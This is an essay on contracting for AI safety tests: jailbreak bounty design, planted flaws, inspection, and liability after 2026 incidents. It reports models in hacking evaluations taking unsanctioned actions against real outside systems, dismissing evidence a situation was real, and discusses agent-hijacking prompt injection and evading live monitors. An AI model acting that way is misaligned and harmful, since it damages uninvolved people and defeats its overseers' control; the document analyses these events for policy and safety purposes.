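Most AI safety bounties pay for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions it should refuse. Anthropic's experience suggests that these become harder to find as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model answer ten forbidden questions. A larger challenge in February 2025 had 339 participants and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, about $160 per participant, and only one had a true universal jailbreak.

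According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, testers later spent over 1,700 hours attacking a newer version. They found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. If a skilled tester's time is worth $100 an hour, the maximum prize pays for 350 hours, whereas the 1,700 hours would have cost $170,000. Some people attack models for fun or reputation, and AI tools can make searching cheaper, but professional testers would probably want a larger prize.

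OpenAI has increased its prizes for biological jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get the same answers with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions from ten to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, without saying whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

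In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for other safety problems, such as text that takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This screens out flukes, since an attack that works one time in ten has only about a one in 600 chance of succeeding in five or more of ten trials. But the rule also excludes that attack from payment, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 users would hijack about 100 of their agents.

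Companies also sponsor contests run by outsiders. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. When Gray Swan's platform opened in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even well-protected models within about a day, and the best contestant was a lawyer. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacks now take more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. In the model's terms, k has risen and q has probably fallen, so the bonus has to grow even if flaws are as common as before.

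The UK's AI Security Institute has used the word "bounty" for paying people to build tests rather than to find problems. From November 2024 it invited proposals for tests of whether AI agents could do dangerous things on their own. Applicants whose designs were accepted got £2,000 for computing, then feedback as they built the test. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test. Payment depended on the quality of the test and not on how any model performed, so the builder had nothing to gain from making a model look dangerous.

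### Why fewer searchers may find more

In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) studied contests in which a buyer pays a fixed prize for the best research result, and found that each contestant puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows, so the buyer in such a contest should limit entry.

Something similar can happen with a bounty. *Crowdsearch* (2023) models one as a contest in which each person decides whether to pay the cost of searching. With the earlier numbers and a £150,000 prize for the first tester to find the flaw, two invited testers can each expect to win £22,500, so both spend the £20,000 to search. Together they find an existing flaw 75% of the time.

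Now suppose ten equally good testers can take part, and none knows who else will. If all ten searched, each would win only about £6,000 on average, so most stay out. In equilibrium, each tester searches with a probability of about 19%. This leaves a 12% chance that nobody searches, and the chance of finding an existing flaw drops to 63%.

The buyer could instead raise the prize to just over £500,000, which would get all ten testers to search. They would almost certainly find the flaw if it existed. The average payout would rise from £45,000 with two testers to about £200,000, which might be reasonable if missing the flaw could lead to a disaster.

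The example assumes that the buyer knows whom to invite, but no buyer would have invited the lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan gets some of both benefits by running an open platform and inviting the top performers to do private work. Anthropic had a more practical reason for limiting entry to the bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). It wanted to give participants timely feedback.

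Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, find that in a large class of contests the buyer does best to invite two suppliers and have each bid the prize it wants after doing the work. Suppose two testers each build a hacking test, and the buyer values one at £500,000 and the other at £400,000. The better tester can ask for almost £100,000 more than its rival and still win, so it has a reason to do good work. If one tester is more efficient, Che and Gale recommend handicapping it so that the weaker one has a real chance and both have to work hard. This format suits building tests better than searching for flaws, because the buyer can compare two finished tests.

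Unlike these two papers, *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) considers the possibility that there is nothing to find. Suppose two testers can each search twice, again with a 40% chance that the flaw exists. If the buyer announces any success at once and gives the first finder the whole prize, testers who hear nothing after the first round know that two searches have failed. The chance of a flaw is then only 14%, and the buyer must offer a prize of about £373,000 to get them to search again.

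If the buyer instead keeps all results secret until a deadline and splits the prize equally among everyone who succeeded, £256,000 is enough. A tester that has found nothing doesn't know whether its rival has succeeded. If the rival has, the flaw is real and half the prize is still available.

Secrecy is hard to keep in a safety test, because the developer should fix a serious flaw immediately and the fix may reveal that somebody found it. But sharing the prize among finders also gives later finders less reason to publish the flaw. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* warns that they have a reason to publish when a company pays only the first finder, in return for silence.

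### What payment for findings does to the findings

The bug bounty for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, worked well for several years. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws from 2019. But in 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5%, as people sent in problems that AI tools had made up. Some reporters insisted that whatever they had found was critical. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report and one in twenty is real, the project spends 60 hours of staff time for every real flaw.

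The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, but they kept coming. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the volume that spring at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost every report involved AI, yet the share that were real was back to 15% to 16%. Ending payment may have driven away the people who sent worthless reports, or the AI tools may have improved. Either way, a buyer that invites reports now needs enough staff to check many plausible ones.

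According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security bounty pays a 15% bonus for a reproducible demonstration, which shifts some of the verification work to the finder. A demonstration proves less in biology, because anyone can confirm that a model gave an answer, but it takes an expert to judge whether the answer is correct and would help an attacker. This leaves finders more room to exaggerate.

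Paying per flaw can also lead testers to look for easy flaws instead of deep ones. With 100 hours, a tester might find ten shallow flaws that pay £2,000 each, or have a one in ten chance of finding a deep one. The deep flaw would have to pay more than £200,000 to be the more profitable choice on average. In curl's bounty, a high-severity flaw paid about ten times as much as a low-severity one, and the project rated only three of its first 73 confirmed flaws as high. That may be due to curl's code as much as to the prices. AI companies avoid some of this problem by reserving their largest prizes for universal jailbreaks.

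The most serious problem for a buyer of safety tests is that a bounty pays nothing for careful evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a flaw exists, and the bounty for finding it goes unclaimed. The chance falls to 2% if five good testers searched, but stays at 40% if nobody did. A buyer that thought these two cases equally likely beforehand should now put the chance at about 26%, so the unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence of safety. Testers who find nothing have no reason to write down what they tried, and confidentiality terms may stop them from publishing it.

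OpenAI can run bounties and still refuse to let its outside assessors' pay depend on their results because the two groups sell different things. A bounty hunter sells a specific attack that OpenAI can try for itself, and nobody treats a lack of reported attacks as evidence of safety. An assessor sells an overall judgement, which other people rely on because they can't check it. Tying the assessor's pay to that judgement would encourage it to exaggerate problems or overlook them, depending on which conclusion earned the bonus.

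An assessor that could also claim a $50,000 bounty for a jailbreak might leave it out of the report and submit it to the bounty program instead. The contract should therefore bar assessors from claiming bounties on a system they are assessing.

### Planted flaws and repeat tests

A buyer can plant flaws to check a tester's effort after awarding the contract, as well as its skill beforehand. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) analyses bounties in which the organiser adds flaws and sets a reward and difficulty for each. Planting flaws helps most when real ones are rare. In the earlier example, the bonus had to exceed £4 million when the chance of a real flaw was 1%. If the buyer plants a flaw that a proper search finds half the time, a reward of just over £40,000 is enough, because the tester knows there is a flaw to find.

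If the buyer pays a tester to find planted flaws, the tester must not be able to distinguish them from real ones or know how many there are. Otherwise it will stop once it has found them all. The buyer also pays for findings that add nothing to its knowledge of the system. Planting a flaw requires the ability to alter the model, which a government normally doesn't have.

Planting errors in the records is easier. Suppose a tester must read 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model cheated, and the buyer adds ten altered transcripts with clear cheating. A tester that reads everything and spots 90% of the cheating it reads will catch at least eight of the ten 93% of the time. An equally accurate tester that reads only half the transcripts will do so 3% of the time. The buyer can tie part of the fee to this result, regardless of whether the final report is good or bad for the developer.

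A buyer could also have a second tester repeat a random share of safety tests, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's pollution audits. How well this deters skipped searches depends on what the second tester compares. If it only looks for a flaw, it exposes a skipped search only when a flaw exists and it finds one. Suppose a tester can save £20,000 by skipping the search, and the buyer repeats one job in five. With a 40% chance of a flaw and a 50% chance of finding it, the risk of exposure is 4%, so the penalty would have to exceed £500,000 to deter skipping. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed £20 million.

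The buyer should therefore compare results that reveal poor work even when the system is safe, such as the model's scores on the same tasks with the same token limit. If such a repeat exposes a skipped search 80% of the time, a penalty of £125,000 is enough. Honest testers can also get different scores, so the buyer should read the first tester's records before imposing a penalty.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

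Another way to reward effort is to ask the tester for a probability and pay for its accuracy. For example, the tester might state the chance r that a second team will find a universal jailbreak within six months. Let x be 1 if the team finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer pays

a − b(r − x)²

where a and b are sums agreed in advance. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the tester earns the most on average by reporting what it believes. If the tester believes the chance is p, reporting r instead costs it b(r − p)² on average, which is zero only when r equals p. With b at £100,000, a tester that believes 20% but reports 5% to please the developer loses an average of £2,250. That is not much of a deterrent if the developer's next contract is worth more.

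The rule also rewards searching, because a tester that has looked can forecast better. Suppose someone later establishes for certain whether the flaw exists. In the original example, where the chance of a flaw is 40%, a search raises the average payment by 9% of b, so b has to exceed about £222,000 to cover the £20,000 cost. If the chance is only 1%, b has to exceed about £4 million, much the same as the bonus. Scoring forecasts removes the bias towards bad news, but it doesn't make it cheaper to get testers to look for rare flaws.

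Smaller stakes suit questions whose answers are less predictable. The buyer could ask a forecaster to predict what score the model will reach when another tester raises the token limit tenfold. Somebody has to run that test, and the forecaster must not be able to influence it.

### Inspecting only some of the work

A buyer that checked every transcript would nearly be doing the test itself. Economists have studied how to pay for work when inspection is expensive, and recent papers apply that research to AI. These papers cover buying AI services, such as answers or code from a language model, rather than safety tests. But the buyer's problem is similar, because a provider can secretly use a cheaper model just as a tester can secretly do less work.

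In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the buyer looks at a cheap, rough signal of quality before deciding whether to pay for a detailed inspection. For a safety test, suppose careless work saves the tester £20,000, a full inspection costs the buyer £15,000 and always detects carelessness, and the buyer withholds £50,000 until it accepts the report. Inspecting slightly more than 40% of jobs at random removes the gain from carelessness and costs the buyer an average of about £6,000 per job.

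Suppose the number of tokens and attempts looks suspicious in 80% of careless jobs and 10% of careful ones. If the buyer inspects only the suspicious jobs, a careless tester loses £40,000 on average, so testers take care and inspections cost the buyer just £1,500 per job. This saving disappears if the counts are no more likely to look suspicious in careless jobs than in careful ones. Saig and colleagues give an example in which inspection without a useful signal costs as much as the better work is worth.

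In theory, random inspection can cost almost nothing, because a buyer that could put £20 million at stake would need to inspect only about one job in 1,000. Saig and colleagues regard this as unrealistic and study two limits on the buyer: an inspection can't lead to a higher payment than no inspection, and the buyer can't commit to how often it will inspect. The second limit is a problem for safety tests, because a buyer that believes its testers are careful has no reason to spend £15,000 confirming it, and testers can work this out. An outside body could choose the jobs for inspection by lot, so that the buyer couldn't quietly stop inspecting.

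*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that two common payment rules fail when the buyer can end the contract at any time. If the buyer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider gets a single payment however good its model is, so it may prefer a cheaper model that succeeds eventually over a better one. If the buyer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model. The paper's solution ties payment to a statistical test, updated as results come in, of whether the provider is using the better model.

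A buyer of safety tests could keep a similar tally using planted flaws. The good testers in the earlier trial find each planted flaw 80% of the time, and the weak ones 40%. The tally starts at 1, doubles each time a tester finds a flaw and falls to a third of its value with each miss. A weak tester's tally stays at 1 on average, however many flaws are planted, while a good tester's averages about 1.7 after one planted flaw and 4.6 after three. If the buyer pays £10,000 times the tally after three planted flaws, a weak tester earns £10,000 on average and a good one about £46,000. The buyer would need to cap the payment, since ten finds in a row would otherwise cost it more than £10 million.

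## Who should bear the loss when access comes late, secrets leak or a test causes harm?

Payment schemes can make testers search harder, but this can also cause harm. In the summer of 2026, tests of AI models' hacking skills affected people and companies that had no part in them, and it was not obvious who should be held responsible.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a routine hacking test on 25 July. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

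The other cases involve Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for leading developers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had affected three outside organisations, all during work with Irregular's test environments. The earliest was in April. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and Meta also disclosed one. In all these incidents, models working on hacking exercises acted against real people or systems outside the test.

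The organisations gave different causes. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

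At Irregular, nobody had intended the models to reach the internet, and Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they couldn't. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration neither company knew about. OpenAI (2026) mentions only a misconfiguration. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the internet access was unintentional and that a fictional target was given a real website's name through "human oversight."

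Whether an error is called a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding could decide who pays for it. A tester that misconfigures an environment has failed to deliver what it promised, but if there was a misunderstanding, the two sides may never have agreed on what the tester promised.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Irregular disabled the test. It also cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both planned independent reviews by METR.

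OpenAI said it would review how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also review how testers report incidents, and its expectations for isolation, monitoring, handling passwords and keys, and when to stop a test. A buyer could use the same list to draft a contract.

### The duties to assign

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Each prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. It should phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The tester should also confirm beforehand that the model can solve the exercise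 by permitted means.

By default, the model gets no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. A live monitor that knows the scope of the exercise must alert a person and end any run that goes outside it. Such runs are hard to detect because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks that the tester asked for. Irregular estimates that these incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A contract should therefore specify what the monitor must detect, who receives the alert and how quickly that person must respond.

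These practices give nearly all the work to the tester, perhaps because a developer wrote them. The developer should also have to preserve the full record after an incident and share it with investigators. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the incidents, notes that AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, whereas Anthropic had full records for its own models. The tester should keep logs that the model cannot edit.

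Contracts should set a deadline for reporting incidents. AISI detected the activity on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI that its model was involved until 3 August. A contract could require the tester to alert the buyer and developer within 24 hours, and affected outsiders as soon as it can identify them. This duty must override the confidentiality terms, or a tester may wait for its clients' permission before warning a victim. Irregular delayed its public account until the relevant customers had commented, although it says the affected parties had received notice.

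A contract between buyer and tester can settle which of them ultimately compensates an outsider harmed by a test, but it can't take away the outsider's right to sue, because the outsider never signed it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers how English law would treat a break-in by an escaped model. A negligence claim over the first incident might fail if the developer could not have foreseen it, but later incidents are easier to foresee. A claim for interference with property is also possible, though no English case yet covers an unintentional break-in of this kind.

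Strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, seems less likely to help. The EU's new product liability rules cover AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they protect consumers, not businesses. Criminal law is of little help after an accident, because the basic hacking offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent, as Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, notes.

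### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

A useful principle is to put a risk on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. If nobody can prevent it at a reasonable cost, it should fall on whoever can most cheaply insure against it or absorb it. Let L be the loss, and suppose a precaution reduces its probability from p to r. The precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than

(p − r)L

Suppose a wrongly configured environment has a 5% chance of causing £1 million of damage, and a check reduces this to 1%, saving £40,000 on average. The tester built the environment and can check it for £5,000, whereas the developer would need £30,000 to inspect it from outside. If the tester bears the loss, it has good reason to spend the £5,000. If the developer bears the loss, it must do the more expensive check itself or pay the tester for the cheaper one.

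Who should bear the loss depends partly on whether the developer allows enough time. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A tester should be able to postpone the start without penalty until it has verified the environment. If the developer insists on starting anyway, it should bear the loss.

Whoever writes an ambiguous instruction should normally bear the loss it causes. AISI wrote its own prompt, which listed systems that were off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In Anthropic's case, the developer's prompt contradicted the tester's environment, and either company could easily have found this by comparing the two. A set-up document that both sides sign before each test would make the comparison routine, and Irregular plans something like it. If both sides sign a document containing a mistake, splitting the resulting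 loss gives each a reason to read the document before signing.

Losses are hardest to assign when a test is run with lowered safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but a test with those safeguards in place would not have measured what the models can do. If the developer had to pay for every consequence of lowering them, it would have a reason to refuse access, while making the tester pay would encourage it to leave the safeguards on and report a weaker result.

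The developer knows the model best. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to two tendencies it had described in earlier model documentation: explaining away evidence that a situation is real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It suspects that flaws in the model's training contributed. Developers should therefore have to warn testers of such tendencies and pay for harm that occurs even when the tester follows the agreed precautions. They also have far more money than most testers. But when a government commissions the test, the developer may refuse to agree to this, and the government will then have to bear that part of the risk itself.

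### When access comes late

Shepparton News reports that AISI gets advanced models under voluntary agreements with the developers. A tester that AISI hires therefore has no contract with the developer, and can't recover its losses from the developer if the model arrives three weeks late.

If four specialists who cost £700 a day each sit idle for 15 working days waiting for access, the delay costs £42,000. Under a fixed price, a tester that expects such a delay half the time has to add £21,000 to its bid, while one that expects no delay adds nothing and may win as a result. If the buyer agrees to pay for waiting time, bids no longer depend on these guesses. The buyer also has some influence over the developer, while the tester has none.

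Paying the tester its full daily rate while access is delayed would leave it no reason to find its staff other work. A lower standby rate, with a duty on the tester to reassign any staff it can, shares the cost more sensibly. After an agreed period, either side should be able to cancel, with the buyer paying for work already done.

Access can also stop for reasons unrelated to the tester. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July discoveries and had resumed them by the end of August. A tester with a perfect record could have lost weeks of work because of a mistake at Irregular. Neither that tester nor its buyer could have prevented the pause, but a government with many projects can absorb the loss more easily than a small nonprofit with one.

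A government should try to secure access before it invites bids. It can ask the developer to agree in writing to:

- the version of the model and which safeguards will be off
- a minimum number of working days, with lost days added to the end
- computing limits and a named technical contact
- what the tester may do with the model's outputs

The buyer can then show these terms to bidders, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Only days when the model works properly should count. METR describes frequent errors, many of them spurious, when it runs large tests on unreleased models.

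A developer that volunteers access will probably not agree to pay damages for delay. If it won't, the buyer can choose its tester in advance but place the order only when the model is available, much as NIST can under its ordering agreements. The buyer could also name a public model for the testers to work on while they wait. Even the European Commission's testers, who have the AI Act's legal backing, may have to wait while a developer disputes the terms.

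### Keeping the model and the results secret

A tester with better access holds more sensitive information that could leak. DSIT's planned framework would have required bidders to comply with Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections against common internet attacks. Suppliers would also have held material that the government marks as sensitive and followed a detailed security plan. DSIT intended to release the plan only with the tender documents, so a small tester could not have known the cost of compliance until bidding began.

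METR's published practice is to use codenames, let only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's outputs, and give each evaluation its own restricted copy of the code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, because that also reveals information. METR has its security tested or audited at least once a year.

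METR still had two incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for public models from a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's systems (METR, 2026). Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of computing, which the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first because its tests use so much computing, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

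The theft shows why a contract may need to divide a single loss between the tester and the developer. METR could have prevented the theft by keeping the key on its own systems. The developer could presumably have reduced the loss by offering a spending limit. A contract could hold the tester responsible for the loss up to the amount of computing it had planned to use, and the developer for the rest.

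In May hackers probed METR's public systems. Around the same time METR accidentally exposed a route to a database of unpublished results, which also contained some sensitive model data by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers obtained any of this data. An outside researcher reported the flaw and received a bounty. METR has since hired a security lead, planned to recruit an engineer and bought more help from consultants. A tester has to cover these costs through its fees or donations.

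By then METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which is based on an outside assessment of how an organisation designs its security controls. A certificate is therefore not proof of security, and a buyer would learn more by asking how a bidder stores keys, limits spending and separates public services from private results.

Contracts should also distinguish between secrets by how much damage a leak would do. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because the company considers such drafts confidential. Leaking that reference would do far less damage than the theft of access to a model without safeguards. A tester that owes unlimited damages for any breach will have to price both risks as though either could ruin it.

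### How these terms change the bids

A *liability cap* is the most that one side can owe the other. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses, such as those from an outsider's claim. Britain's general AI list also has standard insurance requirements, and an order form on Contracts Finder incorporates them into AISI's contract on risks to critical infrastructure.

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a £5 million claim, and the buyer demands an unlimited indemnity. A large consultancy should add about £50,000 to its bid. A small tester that would close after losing £200,000 needs to add only £2,000, an advantage bidders usually have when they can avoid paying the full loss by closing.

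Compulsory insurance removes that advantage but, like a performance bond, may shut out small testers. Insurers have little evidence on which to base a premium. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, but Anthropic found incidents in only about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. The set-ups were so different that neither figure is a good guide to the next test. An insurer might charge far more than £50,000 or refuse to provide cover.

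A liability cap keeps small testers in the competition but weakens their incentive to take care. Suppose live monitoring costs £20,000 and cuts the chance of the £5 million claim from 1% to 0.1%. It reduces the expected loss by £45,000, so it is worth buying. But a tester whose liability is capped at £200,000 saves only £1,800 on average, so it has no financial reason to buy the monitoring. The tester would break even only with a cap of about £2.2 million. A buyer that sets a lower cap should therefore specify the monitoring in the contract and pay for it.

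Security duties favour large firms because much of the cost is fixed. If compliance costs £60,000 a year, a tester with £300,000 of annual income spends 20% of it on compliance, while a consultancy with £6 million spends 1%. The buyer can narrow this gap by letting testers work on the buyer's secure computers, or by paying for security improvements after the award instead of requiring them from every bidder.

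The British record does not suggest that such terms keep small firms out altogether. AISI marked the critical infrastructure contract as suitable for small businesses, and most of the bidders for its cyber and autonomy work were small or medium-sized. But the notices don't show how many other firms read the terms and decided not to bid.

### Strict duties or limited liability?

People outside a test didn't agree to take part and may not know it has harmed them. They also can't see the prompts, the logs or the model's reasoning, so they would struggle to prove who was careless. Lawfare argues more generally that the threat of court judgments gives AI companies a reason to adopt safer practices. Some of the failures were also elementary. A security expert told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures".

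The argument for limiting testers' liability is that they might otherwise turn down the riskiest work, which is often the work a buyer most needs, or remove so much realism from a test that the result means little. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. Even a careful tester may not know which precautions will be enough for the next model. The head of Gray Swan told Semafor that following every existing best practice probably wouldn't be enough.

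Heavy liability can also discourage candour. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular never said how many incidents there were. It contrasts Irregular's account with AISI's, which included counts, times and the models' names. Irregular has commercial clients and might face claims from victims, but outsiders cannot tell whether that influenced what it published.

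A buyer can hold a tester to strict duties while limiting how much the tester might owe. The contract should require the tester to verify isolation, monitor the runs, stop them if necessary and report any incident. It should cap the tester's liability near the amount of insurance the tester can reasonably buy, but the cap should not apply if the tester skips an agreed check or conceals an incident. Prompt reporting could reduce what the tester owes the buyer, but it should not reduce what a victim receives.

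Whichever party bought the test, the developer or the government, should pay for losses above the cap. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for an AI agent's actions may be split among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed it and the user. A victim shouldn't have to work out who is responsible before getting any money. The buyer could promise to pay valid claims first, then recover what it can from the others under their contracts.
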